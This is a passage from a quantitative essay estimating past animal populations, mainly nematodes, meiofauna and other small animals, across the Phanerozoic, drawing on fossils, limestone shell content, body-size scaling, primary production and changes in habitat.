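People have removed mainly large animals. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the biomass of wild mammals was ten times today's before the extinctions that began about 50,000 years ago, and that most of it was in animals over 44 kg. This figure is rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes readers for ignoring the uncertainty in such estimates, and notes that Barnosky, who made a widely used one in 2008, admitted relying on whatever inputs seemed most reasonable.

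Losses have continued since. Greenspoon's group estimated in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s. Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet* gives 60 million for today. Marine mammals lost about 70 percent of their mass, mainly to whaling. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* reports that the local mass of medium-sized and large mammals is 77 percent below its historical level at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, and that the largest species fared worst. A few species have done well, such as the white-tailed deer, which is about as numerous in North America as it was before European colonisation.

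These losses barely change the head count. If land mammals once weighed 200 million tonnes instead of 20 million, and the missing animals each weighed at least 44 kg, then at most 4 billion are missing, or 4 percent of 10^11. Farming has added more animals than that. There were about 24 billion livestock in 2007, including 18 billion chickens.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the combined mass of fish and marine mammals in the upper ocean has fallen by at least 40 percent since 1850. The small animals that swim up from the middle depths each night and return each morning, including many of the most numerous fish, seem to have kept most of their original abundance. Even if the number of all fish had fallen by 40 percent, the earlier population would have been only 1.7 times today's, which is a small difference compared with the tenfold uncertainty in the count. Today's number of vertebrates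 is therefore a good estimate for the last 50,000 years, but today's biomass of land mammals is perhaps ten times too low to use for that whole period.

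## Estimating past abundance from fossils and productivity

The counts so far come from living animals. With some help from bones and old records, they reach back about 50,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the Phanerozoic. For earlier times, researchers have to work from fossils, the body sizes of extinct animals, or the amount of food the Earth produced.

### Why a count of fossils is not a population

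The chance that an animal leaves a fossil that somebody later finds varies enormously. Marshall and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 2.5 billion *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived past the juvenile stage. *Vital statistics, absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (Griebeler, 2023) lists at least 32 of them in public collections, or about one in 80 million. Marshall's team estimated a rate of one in 16,000 where the fossils are most common. Applying that local rate to the 32 animals would give a total of 512,000, about 5,000 times lower than the estimate of 2.5 billion.

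Fossils can also give the wrong proportions between species. *Dinosaur Census Reveals Abundant Tyrannosaurus and Rare Ontogenetic Stages* reports that in the upper part of the Hell Creek Formation in Montana, *Tyrannosaurus* is at least as common as *Edmontosaurus*, the plant-eater that was supposed to be its main food. Among living mammals, fewer than 10 percent of individuals are predators. According to the paper, this is evidence that *Tyrannosaurus* ate many things besides live prey. But its bones may just have survived better, or collectors may have been keener to find them.

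Nematodes are the most numerous animals, but they are among those that leave the fewest fossils, because they have no bones or shell and usually decay soon after death.

The amount of surviving rock also varies, so an interval with fewer fossils did not necessarily have fewer animals. *Sea level controls on Ediacaran-Cambrian animal radiations* finds that little marine rock remains from about 565 to 550 million years ago, probably because sea level was low for much of that time.

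Palaeontologists have mostly counted species or genera (groups of related species). *Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* notes that these counts rest mostly on marine fossils, depend heavily on the counting method, and tend to favour the recent past, which has left more and better fossils. Even a perfect count of species would not give the number of individuals. There are about 9,700 species of birds and only one of Antarctic krill, yet the krill outnumber all birds by at least a thousand to one.

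A layer of fossils builds up over many generations, so it reflects the number of births rather than the number of animals alive at one time. A short-lived clam species therefore leaves more shells than an equally numerous long-lived one.

### The shell content of limestone

Researchers can tell from limestone how much shell material the sea floor received without identifying the species. Much limestone formed in shallow seas from broken shells, fine lime mud and the mineral cement that later filled the gaps. Singh, Ferré and colleagues (2025), in *Macroevolutionary coupling of marine biomass and biodiversity across the Phanerozoic*, compiled the composition of 7,749 limestone samples from the last 541 million years. They took most of the data from counts in 111 earlier studies and added 73 new samples, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

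The measurement is called point counting. A technician cuts a slice of rock and polishes it until light shines through, then looks at it under a microscope. At each of several hundred points, the technician records whether the point falls on a shell fragment, mud, cement or something else. If 60 of 300 points fall on shell, the rock is about 20 percent shell by volume. The standard error from the choice of points is then

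√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. *Seashells through time* (Singh, Ferre and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of the work, gives 200 to 500 points per slice and more than 1.4 million in total. With so many points, counting error hardly affects the averages for whole periods.

Stanford University's *New study shows how biomass changed over 500 million years* gives these average shares:

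| Interval | Shell share of limestone |
|---|---|
| Cambrian | Under 10 percent |
| Much of the 230 million years that followed | Well above 20 percent |
| After the end-Permian extinction | About 3 percent |
| Cenozoic | Above 40 percent |

From the Cambrian to the Cenozoic, the share rose at least fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The rise was uneven, even within the Cambrian. In *Reefs, Animals and Skeletons*, Pruss, Smith and colleagues describe an early peak when archaeocyaths, an extinct group of sponges, built reefs. Shelly animals became scarcer when these reefs declined, and stayed scarce until shortly before the great Ordovician diversification.

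Singh's team checked whether the rise came from differences in where the samples formed. Shells are more common in shallow water, so a shift toward samples from shallower water could look like an increase in life. The team sorted the samples by water depth, latitude and the shape of the sea floor, and found the same trend in each group. An earlier analysis of 2,231 samples, *A 514-million-year record of skeletal content in marine limestones* (Singh, Ferre and colleagues, 2022), compared flat-topped carbonate platforms with gently sloping ramps. The age of a sample accounted for 30 percent of the variation in shell content, while the type of sea floor accounted for only 0.5 percent.

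The team also examined nearly 16,000 abstracts of papers on carbonate rocks. Words such as "fossiliferous" were more common, relative to words for rocks without shells, in descriptions of rocks from periods with high shell content. This is good evidence that the 7,749 samples are typical of limestone, but it does not show that shell content rises and falls with the number of animals.

### From shell content to animals

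A percentage can change because the shells change or because everything else does. Suppose a patch of sea floor gains 10 mm of shell and 90 mm of other material in a given time, so that the rock is 10 percent shell. There are at least two ways for the share to reach 40 percent:

- If the total stays at 100 mm, shell production has to rise from 10 mm to 40 mm, or fourfold.
- If the other material stays at 90 mm, shell production has to rise to 60 mm, or sixfold.

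The share could also reach 40 percent with no extra shells, if the other material fell from 90 mm to 15 mm. Eos reports that limestone probably builds up at a fairly steady rate whether or not there are shells, which favours the fourfold figure. But the world total can change even if the rate at one place is steady. *Phanerozoic Biological Reworking Of The Continental Carbonate Rock Reservoir* estimates that the amount of carbonate rock on the continents grew fivefold in less than 100 million years after the Cambrian expansion of animals. If shells were a growing share of a growing amount of rock, their total grew by more than their share did.

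Not all of the shells came from animals. Single-celled protists called foraminifera make shells, and some algae have hard skeletons. Singh, Ferre and colleagues, in *Seafloor through time*, report that both were rare before the Mesozoic, the era from the Triassic to the Cretaceous. In the Mesozoic and Cenozoic together, foraminifera supply about 42 percent of the skeletal material and algae about 12 percent, which leaves 46 percent for animals. Applying this to the Cenozoic gives

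40 percent × 0.46 ≈ 18 percent of the rock.

That is only about twice the Cambrian share, and no higher than the share during much of the Ordovician to Permian, when nearly all the shells came from animals. The calculation is rough, because the mix of shells in the Cenozoic may differ from the average for both eras. Still, it suggests that much of the later rise came from organisms with no nervous system. The older figures need a similar correction, because sponges also lack a nervous system and make up about 30 percent of the skeletal material before the Mesozoic.

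Animal size also matters. If total shell production rises fourfold while the average shell becomes ten times heavier, the number of shells falls by 60 percent. Changes in seawater could also affect the amount of shell. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Change in Ocean Calcium Shaped Sea Life* describes how changes in the ocean's calcium carbonate seem to have influenced the evolution of foraminifera.

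Nematodes do not appear in this record. Most of them live today in soil or under deep water, whereas most of the limestone samples come from shallow seas. According to the depth calculation for today's sea floor, only about 15 percent of sea-floor meiofauna live in water less than 200 m deep. Shell content can therefore help with a nematode estimate only indirectly, as a sign of how much food reached the bottom of shallow seas. Singh and colleagues interpret the rise in shell content as a result of more food and better use of it.

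### Estimating *Tyrannosaurus* from body mass

Large animals live at lower densities than small ones. The ecologist John Damuth found that, across many species, density falls roughly with the three-quarter power of body mass:

density = a × mass^−0.75

If one species is 10,000 times heavier than another, it has about a thousandth of the density. Marshall and colleagues used this relation to estimate how many *Tyrannosaurus* were alive at one time. Griebeler sets out their calculation:

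1. They combined a growth curve from bones with the animals' chances of survival to get the average mass of an adult, about 5,200 kg, or 5.2 × 10^6 g.
2. They chose a = 980 for mass in grams and density per square kilometre. This assumes a metabolism between that of a large lizard and that of a carnivorous mammal.
3. The density is then 980 × (5.2 × 10^6)^−0.75 ≈ 0.009 per square kilometre, or one animal per 110 square kilometres.
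4. They multiplied this by a range of about 2.3 million square kilometres to get a standing population of about 20,000. (Griebeler's table has 23 million, which looks like a misprint, because only the smaller area gives the published result.)
5. The species lasted for 1.2 to 3.6 million years. With a generation time of 19 years, that is about 127,000 generations, and 20,000 × 127,000 ≈ 2.5 billion animals in total.

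The team estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation a million times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. In the middle 95 percent of results, the standing population ran from 1,300 to 328,000, a 250-fold range. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the constant a. Living species of the same mass differ so much in population density that the 95 percent interval for a covers a factor of about 15 in either direction, and finding more fossils would not narrow it.

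Griebeler objected to how the team had treated births and deaths. They had taken survival rates from the ages of fossil skeletons and worked out how many young each adult must have had to keep the population steady. This gave about 0.2 births per adult per year and a life expectancy at birth of 19 years, although the oldest known animal died at 28. Griebeler thought this implausible for an animal that laid many eggs. She started instead from the number of eggs that an animal of that size would lay, 209 a year for a reptile or 53 for a bird, and worked out how many young must have died.

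Her main result was 1.7 billion animals, with scenarios ranging from 0.7 to 2.4 billion. The standing population fell only from 20,000 to about 19,200, because most of the revision came from a smaller number of generations. The dispute therefore makes almost no difference to the time-averaged population.

### Whether the method works for nematodes

*Dynamics of starvation and recovery predict extinction risk* gives a general version of Damuth's relation, which it also derives from a model of animals that switch between being well fed and starving:

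animals per m² = 0.01 × (mass in grams)^−0.78

The average soil nematode weighs about 0.7 micrograms, or 7 × 10^-7 g, so the predicted density is

0.01 × (7 × 10^-7)^−0.78 ≈ 630 per m².

The measured average is about 3.3 million. Most of the difference arises because Damuth's relation gives the density of one species, whereas soil has many species of nematode. But the average site would need about 5,200 species to reach the total, and soil samples commonly contain dozens. Even if each species were 15 times denser than predicted, as the scatter in the *Tyrannosaurus* calculation allows, the site would still need about 340. Marshall's constant gives a worse prediction, only 40 worms per square metre for each species.

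So the relation underestimates a population that can be checked today. Applying it to the past would also require the number of nematode species and the area each one occupied, and there are no fossils from which to estimate either. *Tyrannosaurus* is unusual in having enough good skeletons to show its growth, lifespan and range. Poust and Varajão de Latorre (2021), who worked on the 2021 estimate, wrote that using the method on other extinct animals would require more research.

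Even without Damuth's constant, past body sizes would show how many worms a given amount of food could support. But small animals are the hardest to measure from fossils. Payne (2009) tracked only the largest organisms of each period, partly because average and minimum sizes are much harder to establish.

The exponent in Damuth's relation is more useful than the constant. An animal's energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its mass, so if population density falls at the same rate, a species uses about the same energy per square metre whatever its size. The relation may therefore result mainly from how a limited food supply is divided, and that supply is easier to estimate for the distant past than the number of worms.

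### Primary production through time

Plants, algae and some bacteria make the organic carbon that feeds nearly all animals. In 2023 Crockford, an earth scientist at Carleton University, and colleagues estimated this primary production from the origin of life to the present. They started from today's total, which Crockford puts at about 200 billion tonnes (200 Gt) of carbon a year, split roughly equally between land and sea.

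For times before animals, one of the few measurements of production by photosynthesis comes from oxygen isotopes, which are oxygen atoms with slightly different masses. Reactions high in the atmosphere give oxygen gas an unusual mixture of isotopes, and photosynthesis dilutes it with ordinary oxygen, so a stronger unusual signature indicates less photosynthesis. Some of this oxygen ends up in sulphate minerals, which can preserve the signature for more than a billion years. The signature's strength also depends on how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air contained, so errors in those amounts cause errors in the production estimate.

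Reinhard (2020) cites this evidence for the view that production was probably less than 10 percent of today's level during parts of the period from 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago. According to ZME Science's summary of Crockford's history, the main later steps are the rise of algae about 800 million years ago and of land plants about 450 million years ago.

Crockford and colleagues estimate that total production over the history of life is 10^11 to 10^12 Gt of carbon. Today's rate sustained for 3.8 billion years would give 7.6 × 10^11 Gt, near the top of that range. From the carbon, they estimate that about 10^30 cells are alive now and that 10^39 to 10^40 have ever lived. These figures are consistent, since 10^11 Gt (10^26 g) of carbon divided among 10^39 cells is 10^-13 g per cell, about as much as a common laboratory bacterium contains.

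These totals are of little use for estimating animal numbers. If each of 10^21 nematodes has about 1,000 cells, together they have 10^24, or a millionth of all living cells. Crockford's team also concluded that, of all the organisms that have ever lived, more were self-feeding than were consumers, and that cyanobacteria were probably the largest group. The number of cells that have ever lived is also a count of births, so it cannot be used as an average population over time. The production curve is more useful, and its most uncertain part, around two billion years ago, comes long before the first animals.

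Even so, how production changed through the Phanerozoic is not well known. Allmon and Martin (2014), in *Seafood through time revisited*, reviewed many kinds of evidence and found that marine production rose overall, but irregularly, and that today's level may not be the peak. On land, *Climate windows of opportunity for plant expansion during the Phanerozoic* used climate models to calculate how much plant life each period could have supported. It found peaks in the Ordovician and from the Jurassic to the Paleogene (the early Cenozoic). But the calculation uses modern kinds of plants for every period, so the Ordovician peak shows only that the climate would have suited forests, which did not exist yet. Planavsky (2021) describes past rates of production as poorly known, with large errors.

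### Scaling animal numbers with food

The number of animals that a food supply can support is

N = P × s × e ÷ b

P is primary production in grams of carbon a year, s is the share that reaches the animals' habitat, e is the share of that food which the animals eat and burn, and b is the carbon that one animal burns in a year. If s, e and b stay the same, N is proportional to P, so halving production halves the number of animals.

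They probably did not stay the same. The table starts with production at half of today's level and changes one other quantity at a time. The twofold changes are only illustrations.

| Change, with production at half of today's | Animals compared with today |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.50 |
| Average body mass doubles | 0.30 |
| Average body mass halves | 0.84 |
| Animals burn half as large a share of the food that reaches them | 0.25 |
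| Twice the share of production reaches the sediment | 1.00 |

Doubling body mass multiplies b by 2^0.75, or 1.68, so the same food supports only 59 percent as many animals. Warmth has a similar effect. By the formula that Potapov and colleagues used for springtails, warming an animal from 5 °C to 15 °C multiplies its energy use by about 2.6. Average metabolic rate may also have changed through evolution. PaleoSynthesis' *Bottom-up controls, ecological revolutions, diversification* describes metabolic rates in the sea as rising in parallel with production and abundance. If so, some of the extra food fueled higher activity instead of supporting more animals.

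The share of food that any one group gets is not fixed. Even if soil nematodes respired all year at the growing-season rate that van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate, they would use only 1.3 Gt of carbon, little more than 1 percent of production on land. A group with such a small share could double in number at the expense of bacteria, fungi or other animals without any increase in plant growth. Stanford University's account of the shell study also suggests that marine life made better use of its food as it became more specialised, which would have raised e over time.

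Food quality could matter too. Sharoni and Halevy (2021), in *Geologic controls on phytoplankton elemental composition*, point out that researchers often assume drifting algae have always had the same chemical composition. A tonne of carbon from algae short of phosphorus or nitrogen may feed fewer animals than a tonne from algae richer in these nutrients.

For the sea floor, the largest unknown may be s, the share of food that reaches the bottom. Even less food would have reached the deep sea if plankton in the early Phanerozoic were smaller and sank more slowly, but more might have reached it if fewer animals were feeding in the water above.

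The rule can still give a rough range for the sea-floor meiofauna of the Cambrian, before there were land plants. Marine production today is about 100 Gt of carbon a year. As a low case, suppose that the whole world's production was still only 10 percent of today's, or 20 Gt. Nearly all of it would have been in the sea, so marine production would have been a fifth of the present amount. As a high case, suppose that marine production already equalled today's. Applied to the present range of 7 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 animals, these give

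0.2 × 7 × 10^19 = 1.4 × 10^19 animals

1 × 3 × 10^20 = 3 × 10^20 animals.

The limited evidence from the shell record is consistent with this range, because a fourfold rise since the Cambrian implies a quarter of today's level, which lies between a fifth and the whole. But the range assumes that only production has changed. If s, e and the average body mass could each be wrong by a factor of two, independently, their combined effect is typically a factor of about three, which widens the range to roughly 5 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^20. If all three errors went in the same direction, it would run from 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21.

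## Allowing for habitats and animal groups that did not yet exist

Scaling today's numbers by past food production assumes that the same kinds of animals lived in the same kinds of places. This is reasonable for shallow-sea mud but not for land. Soil today has more nematodes than the sea floor. It also has nearly all of the world's mites and springtails. Yet no soil had roots in it for about the first quarter of the Phanerozoic.

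### When today's land habitats appeared

The dates below are rounded, in millions of years before the present.

| Habitat | Earliest good evidence | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Ground with small plants | 470 | Spores only; fossils of the plants themselves start about 430 |
| Soil with shallow rooting | 410 | Firm |
| Forest with deeper roots | 390 to 385 | Firm, from stumps and roots still in place |
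| Widespread peat | 320 | Firm, because the peat became coal |
| Open grassland | 25 | Varies by continent; grasses are older than 66 |
| Arctic tundra | 3 | Fairly firm, but earlier ice ages may have had similar ground |

The spores show that plants grew on land by 470 million years ago, but not how much ground they covered. Much better evidence comes from the Rhynie chert in Scotland, where hot springs turned a marsh to stone and preserved its plants and animals in fine detail. Most of the plants there had no true roots. According to *On the origin of euphyllophyte roots*, four of them had only single-celled hairs, 20 to 50 micrometres wide, on their creeping stems or simple rooting structures. The same survey lists rooting branches 0.3 to 2 mm thick on other plants of about that age or slightly younger. The most complex plant at Rhynie already had a separate rooting system, which Hetherington,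 Bridson and colleagues (2021) rebuilt digitally in *An evidence-based 3D reconstruction of Asteroxylon mackiei*. But these plants were small, and soil did not become deep and leaf-covered until there were trees.

The late arrival of grassland hardly changes an estimate of nematode numbers, because land that is now grassy probably had at least as many nematodes when it was wooded. In the 2020 soil database, samples from tropical grassland and tropical moist forest have nearly the same mean number of nematodes, and samples from temperate forest have more on average than those from temperate grassland.

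### Nematodes on bare ground

Cambrian land had no leaf litter and no roots to hold sand and mud in place. The only vegetation was probably a thin crust of bacteria, algae and perhaps fungi on damp surfaces. *The early evolution of land plants, from fossils to genomics* describes growing evidence that such communities dominated the first land ecosystems. Similar crusts today, which also include lichens and mosses, account for about 7 percent of plant production on land.

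Living nematodes show that an animal can survive on so little. Some Antarctic valleys have no plants except a few mosses, but worms there feed on bacteria and algae in the soil. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found a median of 96 nematodes per 100 g of dry soil at Antarctic sites and 81 in hot deserts. With a typical bulk density for dry, sandy ground of 1,500 kg/m³, the Antarctic figure gives

96 × 10 × 1,500 × 0.15 ≈ 216,000 nematodes per m².

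If 10^14 square metres of Cambrian land had been like this, it would have had about 2 × 10^19 nematodes. Taking 7 percent of today's 4.4 × 10^20 gives a similar number, 3 × 10^19. A few desert samples contain far more nematodes than the rest, so using a mean instead of a median could raise the first estimate about fourfold. A generous upper limit is therefore about 10^20.

The true number may have been much lower, or even zero. Most modern deserts have scattered shrubs, which feed soil animals in ways a crust cannot. Modern Antarctic worms also descend from species that had long lived in soil, and they can survive for years dried out and inactive. Nobody knows whether any Cambrian nematode could survive that way. Crusts could probably have fed nematodes, but no fossil shows that they did.

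### How old nematodes are

A molecular clock uses dated fossils to convert the number of genetic differences between two groups of living species into an estimate of how many years ago they split. In *Phylogenomic Insights into the Evolution and Origin of Nematoda*, Qing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sequenced 60 nematode species and dated their evolutionary tree with 135 genes, seven nematode fossils and one fossil of a related worm. They estimated that nematodes originated 531 million years ago, with a 95 percent range of 455 to 620 million.

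The older end of that range is doubtful. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates the origin of the moulting animals, the group that includes nematodes and arthropods, to between about 574 and 553 million years ago. Its molecular clock gives younger dates than earlier ones mainly because it uses revised dates for important fossil sites and narrower limits on how old each group could be. On these dates, a tally that starts 600 million years ago begins slightly before the first animals and tens of millions of years before the first nematodes.

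Other molecular clocks give different dates. *The Ediacaran Origin of Ecdysozoa* notes that molecular studies have implied a much older origin for moulting animals, although their first well-preserved fossils are only about 520 million years old.

Fossil tubes from Brazil once seemed to show that worms like nematodes were alive around the start of the Cambrian. In 2017 the palaeontologist Luke Parry and others described networks of these tubes, 50 to 600 micrometres wide, in rocks from just before and just after the period began. They interpreted the tubes as the burrows of a worm that moved by bending from side to side, as nematodes do. The tubes averaged about 190 micrometres wide, several times the width of most free-living nematodes today.

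Becker-Kerber, Archilha and colleagues, in *Pyritized filaments from the Ediacaran Tamengo Formation indicate diverse microbial and algal communities*, conclude that the older specimens are threads of algae and bacteria, not burrows. With stronger X-ray imaging, they found cells, walls between cells and organic matter inside the walls, none of which an empty burrow would have. Burrows also often cut across each other, but these tubes never do. The threads fall into at least three size groups that probably represent different species. Julião (2026), in *Microfossils interpreted as animal traces were actually algae and bacteria*, reports on the published study and adds that other fossils confirm meiofauna in the Cambrian.

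Parry accepts only part of this. In the Gizmodo article *Study Claims 540-Million-Year-Old 'Animal' Fossils Are Something Else Entirely*, he said that the new study did not examine the slightly younger specimens, and that rocks of similar age in Namibia have comparable traces. *Himatiichnus mangano igen. et isp. nov., a scalidophoran trace fossil* does list meiofaunal traces among the late Ediacaran fossils there. But we cannot tell which animal made a small burrow, so even an undisputed one would show only that some tiny worm was present. That may be enough for a count of small animals, because another worm of the same size could have lived on the same food.

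The earliest definite nematode fossil comes from the Rhynie chert, according to *Widespread mermithid nematode parasitism of Cretaceous insects*. *Signatures of adaptation to plant parasitism in nematode genomes* gives the age of this worm, *Palaeonema phyticum*, as 396 million years and reports that it lived in the air spaces behind the breathing pores of an early land plant. *A New Chytridiomycete Fungus Intermixed with Crustacean Resting Eggs* cites a radiometric date of 407.6 ± 2.2 million years for the chert. Because nematodes rarely fossilise, the fossil gives only a minimum age for the group.

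The move to land is harder to date. Nematodes probably began in the sea, and the branch that split off first still lives mostly there. Qing's team dates the common ancestor of Dorylaimia, whose sampled members all live on land or in land animals, to about 446 million years ago. Two other groups with many soil species, Tylenchina and Rhabditina, date to about 361 and 336 million years ago. According to *Evolution of Animal Parasitism in Nematodes of the Suborder Spirurina*, nematodes may have reached land as early as the Cambrian, mainly because molecular clocks place the ancestors of land plants and land arthropods on land at that time.

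Some ways of feeding may have evolved even later. Many of today's plant-eating nematodes pierce roots with a hollow spear, and the largest group that does so is only about 305 million years old by Qing's molecular clock. Plant-eaters of all kinds make up 28 percent of the nematodes on the soil map, so removing them all would lower the total from 4.4 × 10^20 to 3.2 × 10^20. However, the Rhynie worm suggests that some nematodes were already feeding on plants 407 million years ago.

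### Mites, springtails, insects and copepods

The Rhynie chert also contains mites and a springtail, so the two groups that dominate today's land arthropods existed by 407 million years ago. They may be much older. *A Cambrian–Ordovician Terrestrialization of Arachnids* (Lozano-Fernandez, Tanner and colleagues, 2020) used 27 fossils to date arachnids, the group that includes mites and spiders, and put their origin in the Cambrian or Ordovician. According to *Was There a Cambrian Explosion on Land?* (Tihelka, Howard and colleagues, 2022), fossils of complex land ecosystems start in the Silurian and Devonian, but molecular clocks suggest a much earlier beginning. An early origin doesn't imply high numbers, though, because a lineage can remain rare for a very long time. Mites and springtails could hardly have reached today's average for land arthropods, 77,000 per square metre, before there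 was litter for them to live in.

The origin of insects is even less certain. The usual date of about 470 million years ago agrees with molecular clocks, but there are no insect fossils nearly that old. A few disputed fragments are known from the Devonian, then almost nothing from about 385 to 325 million years ago. Winged insects then appear in several forms at once, which suggests they had been evolving for some time. Wings are tough and easy to recognise, so part of the gap may exist because wingless insects fossilise poorly. Palaeontologists have also attributed the gap to a shortage of suitable rocks and to low oxygen.

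Termites and ants, two of today's most important insect groups, appeared much later. The oldest known termites are about 130 million years old and the oldest known ants a little over 100 million. Together they number at least 1.5 × 10^17 today. Earlier soils may have had other insects in their place, such as cockroaches and beetles, but there is no way to count those insects.

Copepods are the largest problem, since about 10^20 of them may be alive today. Copepod-like jaws have been found in Cambrian rocks in Canada, and the oldest undisputed copepod remains, from Oman, are about 300 million years old. Neither find shows when copepods became common in the open sea. Other small crustaceans are certainly ancient, including *Lepidocaris*, which lived in the pools at Rhynie, and similar animals may have fed on plankton before copepods did. An estimate should therefore allow for some small animals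 in the water before copepods spread, without assuming 10^20 copepods for the whole Phanerozoic.

Most of today's fish also belong to groups that evolved relatively recently. The lineages of lanternfish and bristlemouths, which dominate the middle depths, go back only about 100 million years. Fish first appeared about 500 million years ago, but the early ones lived mainly in shallow water, and their numbers are unknown.

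### The tundra correction

Much of today's soil total comes from the far north, but most of the Phanerozoic was warmer than today, with forest near the poles and no permanent ice. If the northern soils had been like soils further south, the world total would have been lower.

The effect can be estimated from each region's area and its share of the nematodes on the soil map. Boreal forest and tundra cover roughly 25 million km² and have 38.7 percent of the nematodes. Temperate forest and grassland cover 27 million km² and have 24.5 percent, and tropical and subtropical forest and grassland cover 44 million km² and have 20.5 percent. The density in the far north is then

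0.387 × 4.4 × 10^20 ÷ (2.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^6 nematodes per m².

The same calculation gives 4.0 million per square metre for temperate land and 2.1 million for tropical land. In the table, these densities apply to colder regions, and the rest of the map is unchanged.

| Assumption | World total | Share of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Present map | 4.4 × 10^20 | 100 percent |
| Far north at temperate density | 3.7 × 10^20 | 84 percent |
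| Far north at tropical density | 3.2 × 10^20 | 73 percent |
| Far north and temperate land at tropical density | 2.7 × 10^20 | 61 percent |

Even the last case lowers the total by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, much less than the uncertainty in the modern count. Removing all the northern nematodes lowers it by about the same amount.

The estimate leaves out the land that is now under ice. Ice covers about 16 million km² of Antarctica and Greenland, and in warm periods most of that land had plants. At temperate density it would have added 6 × 10^19 nematodes, bringing the second row of the table to 4.3 × 10^20, almost today's figure. At tropical density it would have added 3 × 10^19. Either gain would have been partly offset because meltwater would have raised the sea and flooded some low ground elsewhere.

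The calculation also uses climate to set the number of nematodes directly, although soil carbon matters more. Soils with more than 50 g of carbon per kilogram had many nematodes, whether the average temperature was below 0 °C or above 10 °C. When van den Hoogen and colleagues ran separate regressions on ten of the leading variables, each explained less than 10 percent of the variation between sites, so no simple rule based on temperature can be reliable. The waterlogged coal swamps of the Carboniferous may have been as rich in nematodes as a northern bog. The tropical density is probably too low as well, because the map leaves out leaf litter.

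Estimates for cold periods also need correcting. Large ice sheets existed in the late Ordovician, from the Carboniferous into the Permian, and during the last 34 million years. In the past million years, ice has repeatedly covered most of Canada and Scandinavia, and most of today's northern peat has formed since the ice last melted. The far north today is therefore unusual even for an ice age.

Land arthropods need a slightly larger correction than nematodes. Boreal forest has about 200,000 per square metre, or around 3 × 10^18 in total. At the world average density, it would have about 1.8 × 10^18 fewer. Lowering the tundra's springtails to a tropical density would remove about another 1.2 × 10^18. The world total would then fall from 10^19 to about 7 × 10^18, which is still within the range estimated for today.

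### Whether fewer animals means less activity

Tropical and tundra springtails use similar amounts of energy in total, which suggests that warm soils may have fewer but more active animals. Potapov and colleagues think that food and predators limit springtails in the tropics, while cold limits their activity near the poles. Tropical predators also have to eat more because their metabolism is faster.

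For nematodes, the difference in density is much smaller. By the formula used for springtails, an animal uses about ten times as much energy at 25 °C as at 0 °C. If the far north had a third as many nematodes as now at 25 °C, they would use about three times as much energy in total as they do now. The published estimate of nematode respiration cannot be used to test this, because it applies the rate at 15 °C everywhere.

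A factor of three is probably too high. Worms cannot burn more food than they find, and faster decay leaves less of it in the soil. Yearly averages also exaggerate the contrast, since northern animals feed mostly in summer and spend much of the year frozen or dormant. Energy use is also not a direct measure of what neurons do, although *C. elegans* develops about twice as fast at 25 °C as at 16 °C. Warm periods justify reducing a plain head count by up to 40 percent, but they give no good reason to reduce a count weighted by activity.

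### Land, shelves and the open ocean

High sea levels have flooded large parts of the continents several times, most extensively in the Ordovician and the Late Cretaceous. If the sea covered 30 percent of today's ice-free land, or 4 × 10^13 square metres, it would remove 1.3 × 10^20 soil nematodes at average densities. The new sea floor would gain about 520,000 animals per square metre, or 2 × 10^19 in all. The combined number of animals in soil and sea floor would fall by about a fifth.

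Before land plants, in the Cambrian and Ordovician, flooding by high seas probably increased the total number of small animals, because a square metre of shallow sea floor could feed more of them than a square metre of crust on land.

In the Palaeozoic, the era from the Cambrian to the Permian, shallow shelves seem to have accounted for a larger share of the sea's food production and burial than they do now. From the Jurassic onward, larger plankton with mineral shells spread through the open ocean. Their remains sink faster, so more food probably reached the deep sea floor. Direct evidence is scarce because almost all ocean floor older than about 180 million years has sunk back into the Earth's interior.

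By the lower estimate for today, about 4 × 10^19 of the 7.4 × 10^19 sea-floor meiofauna live below 3,000 m. If that zone once had a quarter of its present food supply and animals, the total would fall to 4.4 × 10^19. Adding the flooded land from the earlier example would raise it to 6.5 × 10^19. The two changes nearly cancel, so the sea-floor total depends more on how much food the whole ocean produced than on where that production occurred.

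### How far back each count reaches

Extending a present-day count into the past assumes that numbers stayed within about a factor of ten of today's. The soil nematode count can reasonably be extended back to the first forests, a span of about 70 percent of the Phanerozoic. The sea-floor count can be extended further, but for the Cambrian it depends on molecular clocks and on the assumption that other small worms made up for any shortfall.

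| Animals | Alive today | Carry back to (million years ago) | Before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-floor meiofauna | 7 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 | 500 | Roughly 5 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^20 in the Cambrian |
| Soil nematodes | 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 | 385 | At most about 10^20 on bare ground, possibly none |
| Mites and springtails | About 10^19 | 385 | Present by 407, in unknown numbers |
| Insects | 2 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 320 | Too few fossils for an estimate |
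| Copepods | 10^19 to 10^21 | No firm date | Present by 300; other small crustaceans are older |
| Fish | 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 | 100 | Fish since about 500, in unknown numbers |

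## Allowing for changes in oxygen

Extending today's sea-floor count back to the Cambrian assumes that animals could always live on most of the sea floor. They can today because cold water sinks near the poles and carries oxygen to the bottom of nearly every ocean. In the early Phanerozoic, the air probably held much less oxygen, and large parts of the deep sea may have had none.

### Reconstructing past oxygen

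Oxygen makes up 21 percent of the air today. Bubbles in ice cores preserve old air, but only from the last 2.7 million years. For earlier times, geochemists estimate oxygen levels using several indirect methods. *Evolution of Atmospheric O2 Through the Phanerozoic, Revisited* (Mills, Krause and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods.

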